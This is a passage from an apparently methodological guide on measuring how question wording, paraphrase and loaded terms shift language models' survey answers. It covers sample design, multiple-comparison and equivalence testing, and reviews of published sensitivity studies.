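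| 8 | 250 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 125 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The error from random answers is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of calls. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for models that grade other models' answers. On these assumptions, most of the improvement comes from the first eight frames, and going beyond 16 brings no further improvement. Good frames also take human effort to write and check, so stopping at eight or twelve is reasonable.

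Repeats add little once a test has many personas. Using two repeats in the 16-frame row would halve the number of personas, which would raise the error from personas without reducing the error from random answers. In Helm and Priebe's simulations, the best division of calls in nearly every setting used equal numbers of personas and repeats, and ten times as many phrasings. With that division, 10,000 calls per message would cover 100 phrasings, ten personas and ten repeats. That is practical when a model writes the phrasings, but few testers could write 100 sentences around a blank without some sounding odd.

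*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) tested both repeated and reworded prompts by having models sort statements about values. Three repeats were enough for fairly stable results. But when the prompt was paraphrased for GPT-5.1, the correlation between the average rankings from the different wordings was only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. More repeats would have measured each wording's average ranking more precisely, but would not have brought the rankings closer together.

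Experiments on people have similar limits. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) simulated experiments on how people produce words. In one case, a study with 20 items had less than a 60% chance of detecting the effect even with 96 participants, and adding items often helped more than adding people. Chapala and colleagues had the same problem with simulated respondents. They used 5,441 personas, and drawing a new set barely changed the overall result. But they had only ten survey questions, and most of the average effects didn't hold up once they treated the question as the unit of analysis.

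Wording isn't always the main source of error. In Messing's safety benchmark, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the final score, while the choice of judge contributed 43.8%. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, wording and its interactions contributed 2.7%. In those tasks a model grades a reply or finds a correct answer, so wording may matter less than it does in opinion questions. The share due to wording also depends on which prompts are included. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Including it and marking its cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%.

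A small pilot is therefore better than a fixed rule. For the hospital question, four frames, 50 personas and three repeats for each word would take 1,200 calls. The repeats are worth including in the pilot because without them the tester can't separate the effect of a frame from random variation. *Brittlebench* (2026), which divides the variance in benchmark scores in a similar way, describes its estimate for prompts as an upper bound for that reason. Four frames give only a rough estimate of F, so it is safer to plan for a somewhat larger value.

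### Looking at each frame

The calculations above treat the frames as a sample from all the reasonable ways to ask the question. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disputes this approach because researchers choose their materials deliberately, so nothing guarantees that the chosen ones represent the rest, and a more elaborate statistical model can't change that. Simonsohn prefers five to ten carefully chosen items, with the effect plotted for each, to check that the effect has the cause the researcher claims.

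One example is a study of when people find it acceptable to reveal somebody's secret wrongdoing. On average, they found it more acceptable if the act was intentional. But nearly half of the 20 scenarios showed no such effect, and the largest effect came from a scenario in which a man cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. People may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him for an intentional act.

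For a wording test, Simonsohn's objection limits the conclusion more than it changes the calculation. The sign-flip test can show that "requirement" beats "mandate" more consistently than chance would explain in frames like these eight, but not that the same would happen in a leaflet or a speech. The tester should still calculate the average and its error, and print every gap beside them, as in the hospital grid.

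A plot of the gaps can also show when an effect depends on one frame. Gaps of +33, +1, 0, −1, +2, 0, −2 and −1 average four points, the same as in the grid, but the first gap accounts for all of that average, so it would be sensible to reread the first question. Gaps normally vary somewhat by chance, even if the word has the same effect in every frame. Simonsohn therefore draws the range that chance alone would produce, so that readers don't invent a reason for every high or low point.

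### Testing several words at once

When a tester compares several words, the Holm correction limits the risk of a chance result by making the threshold stricter. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With k words, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/k, the next no more than 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

Suppose a tester compares "requirement", "rule" and "order" with "mandate" and gets p-values of 0.016, 0.008 and 0.20. Under the Holm correction at the 0.05 level, the difference for "rule" is significant because 0.008 is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The difference for "requirement" is also significant because 0.016 is below 0.05/2, or 0.025. The difference for "order" is not significant because 0.20 is above 0.05. The correction remains valid even though the three comparisons use the same "mandate" answers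 and so aren't independent.

Testing more words requires more frames. With ten words, the smallest p-value has to be 0.005 or less, which a two-sided test with eight frames can't reach even if all eight gaps have the same sign. Nine frames can reach it, with a minimum of 0.004, and so can eight if the tester predicted the direction and uses a one-sided test. The p-value of 0.016 for "requirement" would be too high in a list of ten words.

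The study of group conformity mentioned earlier covers 396 questions and marks the results that pass a Holm correction separately from those that pass an uncorrected permutation test. If there were no effect on any question, the uncorrected test could still flag about 20 of them.

The correction has to cover every comparison the tester tried and would have reported as a finding if the result had been positive, including those with other models, groups of personas and answer formats. It doesn't depend on the number of calls. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that language models make the problem of multiple comparisons worse because trying another variation is so easy. The note written before the first call should therefore name one main comparison, such as "requirement" against "mandate" on one model with the two-option question, and describe the rest as exploratory.

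### Showing that an effect is negligible

A p-value of 0.73 for the placebo swap doesn't prove that "staff" and "employees" produce the same answers. A test with few frames or noisy answers would often give a high p-value even if the swap mattered. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion was based only on a nonsignificant result.

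No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a tester can choose the smallest effect that would matter and show that the true effect is probably smaller. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. If the smallest effect that matters is three points, one test must rule out an effect of −3 or lower and the other an effect of +3 or higher, each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

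This check and the ordinary test for a difference together have four possible outcomes. The table shows one invented example of each, with eight frames and a margin of three points. The first two rows use the gaps for the second model and the placebo swap.

| Average gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5.0 | 2.2 to 7.8 | 2.8 to 7.2 | There is an effect, and it may well matter |
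| +0.5 | −1.9 to 2.9 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Any effect is negligible |
| +1.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.6 to 2.4 | There is an effect, but it is negligible |
| +1.5 | −1.8 to 4.8 | −1.2 to 4.2 | Undecided |

The last row is the one people most often misreport as "no effect". Its average gap is the same as in the row above, but the gap varied more from frame to frame, so the data fit both a small effect in favour of "mandate" and a four-point effect in favour of "requirement".

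The margin for calling an effect negligible has to be set before the results are known, since a margin chosen afterwards can make almost any effect look negligible. For example, the placebo swap passes with a margin of three points but would fail with a margin of two. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model changes its performance, registered its analysis in advance and ruled out treating an undetected difference as proof of equivalence.

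*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five points to test whether eight models behaved alike, because that group differed from the more faithful models by 30 to 48 points. It also reported the results for margins of three and seven points. For the hospital question, the margin depends on how the result will be used. A hospital choosing a word for an announcement might ignore any gap below three points, whereas a pollster tracking a policy with about 50% support might care about a gap of two.

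Narrower margins require more frames. If the gaps between frames have a standard deviation of three points and the true effect is zero, about ten frames give an 80% chance of confirming that the effect is within three points. A margin of 1.5 points takes about 35 frames. When theory and practical needs don't suggest a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect, which at least lets readers see what the test could rule out.

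An average near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Simonsohn reanalysed an experiment in which students chose partners for a task from photographs. Students chose Black partners 23% of the time when the pose was expansive and 22% when it was constricted. But pose changed the result for individual photographs by an average of 12.7 percentage points in one direction or the other, and about half of those differences were statistically significant. In a wording test, a narrow interval around zero shows that the word doesn't push answers in a consistent direction across the frames, but the word may still have a large effect in any one of them.

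## How far answers move when the meaning stays the same

In the invented hospital grid, support for a "mandate" ranged from 46% to 58% depending on how the question was worded. Real experiments also find that answers change when the meaning stays the same, but researchers disagree about how much. Some conclude that phrasing sways language models too easily for their answers to count as opinions, while others find that large models are about as consistent as people. Their results conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because the researchers measured different things.

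### Experiments that found unstable answers

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to nine models without assigning them personas. The models included Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Each model answered the original questions and 11 altered sets, repeating each question 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews across all nine models.

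Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced five words in each question with synonyms to make one altered set, and rephrased the whole question to make another. The researchers then counted how often the 25 answers came out in exactly the same proportions as before. For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the proportions often stayed the same on more than half of the questions, but the smallest Llama model averaged fewer than 5%. In most models, rephrasing the whole question changed the answers more than replacing five words did.

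All nine models also favoured the option listed last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when that option was listed last instead of first. Combining a paraphrase with reversed options gave the least stable answers in eight of the nine models.

Exact agreement is a very strict standard. If a model splits evenly between two options and the wording has no effect, two sets of 25 answers will have the same proportions only 11% of the time. At a 90/10 split, they will match only 19% of the time. A model therefore scores well only if it gives nearly the same answer on every repeat. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models varied more between repeats, so part of these models' poor score is probably due to random variation rather than sensitivity to wording.

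Many studies use fewer than ten paraphrases of a question, so their results depend heavily on which ones they include. *Yes, no, maybe?* (Haller, Vamvas and Jäger, 2024) used 500 for each statement in the Political Compass Test. Even models with high overall stability reversed their answers for certain paraphrases, and the same model's answers could be stable on one statement and erratic on another. Models also tended to agree more with statements that had a positive tone. Slightly warmer wording could therefore raise support for the hospital rule without changing the rule.

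Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, tested five models on 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education, with five paraphrases of each. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero. About 90% of the answers from DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the model's most common answer to that question. The share was somewhat lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

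That 90% is less impressive than it sounds. With five paraphrases, a model that chose "Yes" or "No" by tossing a coin would still match its own most common answer nearly 70% of the time. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore also compared the answers to originals and paraphrases using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three steadier models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, and the other two scored only 0.31. A model's answers can match often and still have a low kappa if it gives the same answer to almost everything. If a model said "Yes" 92% of the time, its answers would match about 85% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.32. If its answers were evenly split, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

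Some of the changed answers may also be reasonable, because some paraphrases change the question. One original question asks whether higher education "should be provided at no cost to students". A paraphrase asks whether students should "have the right" to attend without paying fees, but someone might favour free tuition without considering it a right. Another asks whether it would be fair to remove the "financial burden", which could include rent. One of the two researchers checked all 1,000 paraphrases and adjusted about 7% of them, but these two remained in the set.

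### Experiments that found models about as steady as people

Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. Their paraphrases about transgender health coverage used both "mandate" and "requirement". They compared their models with 81 people, each of whom answered all the paraphrases of a question. Models with at least 34 billion parameters, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were about as consistent as the people or more consistent.

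The same models were less consistent on controversial American topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. Across related questions on one topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent when the topic was uncontroversial, while GPT-4o was about 17% more consistent. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?*, Moore called the models "actually incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics".

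However, the euthanasia result comes mainly from related questions, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal. People can reasonably answer those differently, so the result is weaker evidence about pure rewording. Still, vaccination rules are controversial, so a tester should expect answers about them to move more than answers about national parks.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, also found a model that was about as consistent as people. They collected 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, translated them into English and had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each. Six models answered every prompt 30 times. On a sample of 50 statements, six students had an average kappa of 0.90 between their answers to the original and to a paraphrase. Llama 2 70B scored 0.89, and the other five models scored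 between 0.52 and 0.66.

Adding "not" to a statement was much harder for the models. It should reverse the answer, so a strongly negative kappa is better. The students scored −0.69 and the best models only −0.36. A model can therefore be as steady as people under paraphrase and still handle a statement's content worse. This is another reason to word every frame in the hospital grid so that "Support" always means support for the rule.

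The comparison with people in Moore's study has biases in both directions. The models saw each version of a question separately, but participants who see several versions may notice and repeat their answer, which makes people look steadier. However, the study used the probabilities that models gave each option, while counting a person's answer as entirely one option. This makes models look steadier, especially those that are unsure of their answers. If a model moves from 60/40 to 40/60, its preferred answer flips, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.03 bits, compared with a full bit for a person who flips.

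### What explains the disagreement

The simplest explanation is that researchers count changes differently. Suppose each paraphrase has an independent 10% chance of changing a model's answer. With five paraphrases per question, about 90% of answers will stay the same, but 41% of questions will have at least one changed answer. With 500 paraphrases, practically every question will. "About 90% consistent" and "even stable models flip" can therefore describe the same model.

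Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of 62 propositions, but they also counted any change across ten phrasings. If changes are again assumed to be independent, a chance of only about 5% that each phrasing changes the answer would produce that result. In practice, changes cluster on certain questions, as Haller and colleagues found, so a model can be completely steady on most of a questionnaire and answer nearly at random on the rest.

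Differences in counting don't fully explain why results vary. Two studies calculated the same statistic for GPT-3.5 and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and got very different results.

| | Kappa in Ceron and colleagues | Kappa in Alhetelah and Ahmad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.89 (Llama 2) | 0.31 (Llama 3) |
| People | 0.90 | Not tested |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Voting-advice websites need statements that parties disagree on, so a model is likely to support some and oppose others. A model may answer "Yes" nearly every time to general opinion questions written by a chatbot, such as whether education should be free, and this lowers kappa even when few answers change. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 gave the same answer to 93% of Alhetelah and Ahmad's prompts, which would be unsurprising if one answer dominated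 in both.

Ceron's team also kept only the most frequent of the 30 answers to each prompt, which removes much of the random variation. Their models had no "Neither" option, and the two studies used Llama models from different generations. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to any one difference.

**Answer format.** Moore's team found models somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice, although Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern across related questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also reports that answers varied less across five runs in multiple choice than in open text. But classifying free text also adds variation. When three models classified the open answers in that study, any two of them agreed on the category of only 70% to 78% of the answers from open-weight models, and 40% to 58% of those from closed models.

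Prompt wording can also affect how much judges agree. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), agreement between three judges was 0.91 when the prompts followed a template and 0.82 when a language model wrote them. An evaluator who combines free-text answers with varied prompts therefore risks mistaking disagreement between judges for a change in the model's opinion.

A rigid scoring program can also make answers look less stable than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring by answer probabilities or by exact matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses a synonym. When a language model judged the answers instead, the scores varied far less between templates. Opinion surveys have no correct answers, but a program that doesn't count "I'm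 in favour" as "Support" would cause the same problem.

**Model size.** Larger models usually answer more consistently, and the clearest evidence comes from comparisons within one model family. In Ceron's study, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.63 to 0.89 as Llama 2 grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found a less regular pattern in newer but small models. Llama's consistency stayed at about 37% from 1 to 3 billion parameters, then rose to 62% at 8 billion, while DeepSeek's rose from 23% at 1.5 billion to 47% at 14 billion. These percentages are low partly because the prompts varied the task as well as the wording. Some were multiple choice, while others asked the model to respond to or comment on politicians' posts.

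Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that a model's training and design matter more than its size. Their data can't establish that, because they give the parameter count of only one of their five models, Llama 3 70B.

Findings conflict on whether instruction tuning makes answers more consistent. Moore's team found that base models were generally more consistent than their tuned versions. Kandlinger and colleagues, who reworded the answer scales, found that tuning cut the variation by about half. Ceron's team dropped base models because they gave no reliable answers. The conflict may again come from how consistency was measured. A base model that gives both options a probability near 50% on every question would look very consistent in Moore's study, because its probabilities barely move, but its answers would be close to random.

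### The same changes tested on people and models

Moore's and Ceron's comparisons test whether a person contradicts themselves. A silicon sample stands in for a survey, so a closer test compares the answers of two groups that read different wordings. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) ran such a test at the University of Bamberg in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*

The researchers asked people and five models to label short texts, for instance by how offensive they were or what emotion they expressed. Each of the two tasks given to people had a basic instruction and nine variants. Some variants changed only a small detail, such as a conjunction or the capitalisation of a label, while others replaced the labels or asked for a confidence score. Ten people labelled each text under each variant, and nobody saw more than one variant of the same task. The models gave 100 answers for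 every text and variant.

The average divergence from the basic instruction was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but most of the human figure is probably sampling noise, because ten answers give a much rougher distribution than 100. That would explain why the human figure barely depended on what had changed. Its standard deviation across variants was 0.03, compared with 0.14 for models. In the offensiveness task, changing a conjunction gave a divergence of 0.31 for people and between 0.03 and 0.10 for the models.

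A chi-square test, which compares how often people chose each label, is more informative. Eight of the 18 variants changed people's answers significantly, when chance alone would produce about one. New label sets had the largest effects. Reversing the labels changed ratings of offensiveness, and a typo in a label changed which emotion people chose, so superficial changes affected people too.

Even this test may overstate the effect of the instructions, because it treats the answers as independent although each person labelled 20 texts. If one group happened to include several strict raters, their strictness would look like an effect of the wording. A tester who counts 500 personas as 500 independent answers makes the same kind of error, except that those answers share a wording rather than a rater.

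In the offensiveness task, replacing a verb in the instruction with a synonym moved the models' answers by 0.03 to 0.10, while changing the set of labels moved them by 0.09 to 0.65. This supports keeping "Support" and "Oppose" fixed in every frame, although labelling texts is not the same as stating an opinion. Llama 3.3 70B was the steadiest of the five models, in line with the results on model size.

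### High correlations and changed scores

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri show how a questionnaire can seem both stable and unstable under rewording. They gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. The models answered each of the 62 statements four times, with each statement in a separate call, without a persona and at a temperature of 0.5.

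To reword the statements, the researchers used DeepL, a translation program, to translate each language version into German and back. This changed 53 of the 62 English statements. They calculated the correlation between a model's average answers to the official and reworded statements. A correlation near 1 means that statements with high agreement in one wording also had high agreement in the other. Across all five models, the correlation was 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French.

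The estimated political differences between languages were much less stable. In the table, a positive gap means a model scored further right on the economic axis in Spanish or French than in English.

| Model | Correlation in English | Spanish minus English, official | Spanish minus English, reworded | French minus English, official | French minus English, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | +2.13 | −0.03 | +4.78 | +2.59 |
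| GPT-4o | 0.94 | −0.06 | −1.91 | −0.94 | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | −0.09 | −1.03 | −1.72 | −3.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.00 | −1.47 | +0.31 | −0.50 |
| Mistral Large | 0.91 | −1.72 | −1.56 | −1.31 | −1.53 |

With the official wording, GPT-3.5 seemed clearly further right in Spanish than in English, while Qwen showed no difference. After rewording, GPT-3.5's difference disappeared and Qwen moved well to the left in Spanish.

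Both sets of results can be correct because a correlation is unaffected by a shift that all the statements share. Suppose a model's support for four hospital rules is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% with one wording, and 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% with another. The correlation is 1, although support for every rule rose by ten percentage points. That shift does change an average or a total score.

The correlation covers all 62 statements, but only 18 count towards the economic score. A few changed answers among those 18 can therefore move the score noticeably while the correlation stays high.

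A gap between languages is also a difference between two scores, so rewording either questionnaire can change it. Rewording the English questionnaire moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. In the table, the gaps for four models moved 0.8 to 2.2 points to the left in both language comparisons. The simplest explanation is that rewording shifted the English scores, which both comparisons use. A change in the English questionnaire would then look like a change in how the models answer in Spanish and French.

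The official and reworded versions ran in separate sessions, and random variation contributed to the differences between their answers. Translation through German may also have changed the meaning of some statements. For these reasons, Levy Yeyati and colleagues don't attribute the changes in English to wording alone.

Likewise, answers to the "mandate" and "requirement" versions could correlate at 0.95 across 60 policies even if "mandate" lowered support for every one of them. The average gap between the two versions in the hospital grid would show this, as long as both words appear in the same frames.

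### How far the results apply to current models

Vendors have replaced most of the models behind these figures, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5.2 is the newest model here with a direct figure for reworded political questions. Its correlation of 0.95 in English is well above GPT-3.5's 0.81, but rewording still changed the gap between its Spanish and English economic scores by 0.9 points, and the gap between its French and English scores by 1.3.

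*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gives indirect evidence on newer models, including GPT-5.4. The models voted on 48 Swiss referendums with three amounts of information, and kept the same position 81% to 96% of the time. The evidence is indirect because the study added information instead of rewording the questions, and new information may justify a change of vote. High consistency can also come from a fixed tendency to give one answer, as it can in Alhetelah and Ahmad's study. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 referendums, so any two of its votes would usually match regardless of the question. Its share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% when it received the full text.

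Open models also still react to wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the instructions, language, option order and persona wording of the Political Compass Test for models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Each factor had a statistically significant effect in all seven models with more than a billion parameters. Larger models followed an assigned political persona more clearly, but the unwanted effects remained. These significance tests don't measure how much a typical rewording changes the answers.

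None of these figures translates directly into percentage points of support for a hospital rule. Kappa and flip shares don't show which way answers moved, so a kappa of 0.65 could occur whether the frames give nearly the same total or differ by 15 points. Most of the experiments also left out personas, which can make answers more fixed or change which phrasings matter. The tester therefore needs to measure the spread between frames on the same model, with the same personas and answer format, before interpreting a four-point gap between "mandate" and "requirement".

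## How far answers move when one loaded word or phrase changes

Several experiments have tested whether changing loaded words steers a model's answers. Partisan terms usually move answers towards the side that uses them, but the size of the shift varies greatly between models and topics. For some phrases, the rest of the sentence can reverse the effect.

### Nine older models on "allow" and "forbid"

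*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues; preprint 2023, journal version 2024) describes an early test using 2,578 pairs of questions built from Pew surveys. Some pairs contained a change known to sway people, such as a leading "Wouldn't you agree". Others added only typos as a control, because earlier research on reading suggested that typos would not change people's answers. In 40 pairs, the second question used "forbid" where the first used "allow" or a similar word. Each model answered every version 50 times by choosing a lettered option.

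The score in the table is the share of answers against allowing something minus the share in favour of forbidding it. A positive score means the model follows the pattern Rugg found in people. The last column shows how far answers to the same questions moved, in either direction, when the letters inside each word were scrambled.

| Model | "Allow"/"forbid" score (points) | p-value | Change from scrambled letters (points) |
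|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −60.4 | <0.001 | 10.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | −55.1 | <0.001 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | −42.2 | <0.001 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −7.1 | 0.37 | 24.6 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −7.3 | 0.33 | 23.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +4.0 | 0.55 | 16.0 |
| Solar (tuned Llama 2 70B) | +6.8 | 0.21 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +25.3 | <0.001 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +8.6 | 0.11 | 10.1 |

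Only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly followed the human pattern. Its answers moved 25 points, close to Rugg's 21, but scrambled letters moved them almost as far. The three base models showed a large effect in the opposite direction, and the other five models showed no clear effect.

The base models' scores may mostly reflect a tendency to pick the same letter, rather than the change of verb. "Yes" was option A in both versions, and the score compares "No" in one version with "Yes" in the other. A model that picks A 80% of the time, whatever the question, would score −60, very close to Llama 2 7B's score. The base models' gaps were also largest on the questions they answered most confidently. That fits a letter preference, whereas among people the gap seems to come from those without a firm view.

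The base models also seldom gave a usable answer. Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until they had 50 valid answer letters, which took about 7,000 attempts per question with Llama 2 7B. They dropped GPT-4 because it returned no valid answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

Many of the pairs weren't minimal pairs either. In one sample pair from Tjuatja and colleagues' preprint, the first question is whether it is "good" for American colleges to accept international students, and the second is whether colleges should be "forbidden" from accepting them. Someone could doubt that accepting them is good without wanting to ban it. In another pair, the first question is about advertisers using facial recognition and the second is about employers using it to track attendance.

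Each Llama 2 chat model is a base model that has been through chat training, which is instruction tuning plus training on people's ratings of replies. The chat models generally reacted less than the base models to the wording changes that sway people, but more to the removal of a middle option. Typos also moved the chat model further than the base model in 21 of 27 comparisons, and the effect was 68% larger on average. With "allow" and "forbid", chat training mostly removed an effect that ran opposite to the human one, so the usual summary that chat training makes models less human-like doesn't fit that result.

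All nine models belong to the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The method remains more useful, especially its comparison of a loaded change with a harmless one on the same questions.

### Terms that one political side prefers

*Framing the Narrative* reports the closest published test to the hospital question. It swapped contested political terms in otherwise matching questions, so one version might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". The study covered ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, used about 115 question pairs in each answer format, and ran every question five times.

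Answers were scored from 1 to 5 according to which side they favoured. A positive effect in the table means answers moved towards the side that uses the term. The last column comes from a separate test that kept the question fixed and described the user as liberal or conservative.

| Model | Term effect, multiple choice | Term effect, free text | Gap between liberal and conservative users |
|---|---|---|---|
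| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +1.55 | +0.92 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.28 | +0.41 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +1.27 | +0.82 | 1.12 |
| Command A | +1.19 | +0.65 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | +1.01 | +0.80 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +1.01 | +0.36 | 0.68 |
| Falcon 3 10B | +0.91 | +0.72 | Not available |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +0.51 | +0.27 | 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.35 | +0.32 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.16 | +0.25 | Not available |

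All 20 term effects are positive, and all stay significant when the analysis treats questions on the same topic as related. This is good evidence that loaded terms steer models' answers, although the study had no placebo swap for comparison.

The spread between models matters as much as the average. DeepSeek's multiple-choice effect was almost ten times Gemini's. Changing the terms moved GPT-6 Luna's answer to the opposite side of the issue in 21% of multiple-choice pairs, compared with less than 1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini. All three are recent closed models, so a tester can't assume that a new model is unaffected by wording, or that one vendor's result holds for another's model.

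The effect also varied by topic, averaging 1.10 points for Gaza, 0.83 for healthcare and only 0.28 for immigration across the models and both formats. Immigration has some of the best-known loaded terms in politics, so this is another case where someone choosing words by intuition would have tested the wrong ones.

Many of these swaps change the meaning much more than replacing "mandate" with "requirement" does. In one pair, the first question asks whether Britain should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion". The second replaces "the Ukrainian government" with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion" with "Russia's special military operation". Two phrases change at once, and "unprovoked" makes a claim about who started the war, so a model that gives different answers may be responding to that claim. The researchers acknowledge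 this and describe their result as sensitivity to politically loaded wording, not to exact synonyms.

### A tag whose effect depends on the sentence

A phrase can also be loaded without being partisan. Adding "right?" to a question shows which answer the speaker hopes for. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested this tag on 106 models with 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy. A typical prompt said that Luna was the better choice, added "right?", and asked for only "Yes" or "No". Each decision had two reasonable options, and Parikh tested both to cancel out any preference a model had for one of them.

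The July version of the study used one neutral question for comparison. The October revision used three, and the effect of "right?" differed depending on which one it was compared with.

| Neutral question | Agreement without a tag | With "right?" | With "maybe?" | Effect of "right?" (points) | Models that agreed significantly less / more with "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% | −7 | 35 / 8 |
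| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% | −1 | 14 / 12 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% | −17 | 81 / 0 |

The effect sometimes changed direction within a single model. Qwen 2.5 72B agreed 16 points more when "right?" replaced the first neutral question and 17 points less when it replaced the third. The effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo was +29 points with both options named but close to zero with the third question. A tester who had tried only one sentence would have reported a clear result that didn't hold for the others.

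Most of the difference comes from the neutral question. When a change of wording raised a model's agreement with the neutral question by ten points, its agreement with the version ending in "right?" rose by only about six, so the measured effect of the tag fell by about four points although the tag had not changed. Answers to two "neutral" questions can differ as much as answers to a neutral question and a loaded one.

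The same problem affects one result in *Framing the Narrative*. Relative to ordinary survey questions, wording that favoured the side labelled "pro" moved answers by 0.74 points, while wording that favoured the other side moved them by 0.23. This difference may come from the survey questions, which were separate questions with their own wording, rather than from models being easier to push in one direction. A different set of survey questions might have given a different balance.

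Comparing two loaded versions of the same sentence avoids the problem. In every wording, at least 102 models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 21 to 30 points on average. The hospital grid compares its two words in the same way.

The tag's effect has also changed across model releases. With the first neutral question, it went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and in four other model families it also went from zero or above to below zero. The trend was weaker when the question named both options and absent with the third question. Even so, it is a good reason not to assume that a word affects a new model as it did an old one.

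Parikh couldn't distinguish a "No" from a refusal. Of 47 longer replies that began with "No", a reader judged 24 to be refusals or some form of "it depends". A negative effect may therefore reflect refusals to choose rather than disagreement. A tendency to answer "Yes" also explains some of the positive effects. When letters replaced "Yes" and "No", Phi-4's effect fell from +24 points to +6, but 48 of the 49 clearly negative effects stayed negative.

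### Changes of grammar and synonyms with no intended slant

Rewording that isn't meant to slant a statement gives a rough baseline for judging the effect of a loaded word. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote 239 policy statements from the voting-advice set that Ceron and colleagues had used. Four kinds of rewrite kept the meaning. For example, in "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry," "request" became "make a request for", or the sentence began "It is the vaccination certificate that". Two other kinds reversed the meaning.

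Four small open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families rated every version 30 times on a seven-point scale. A rewrite that kept the meaning typically moved the average rating by 0.3 to 1.2 points, depending on the model and the type of rewrite. "Make a request for" and similar phrases had the least effect. Ratings from the larger model in each family moved less, partly because they stayed closer to the middle of the scale. These figures give the typical size of a shift without its direction, so they can't be compared directly with the term effects above. They do show that a half-point shift on such a scale is not unusual for a small model.

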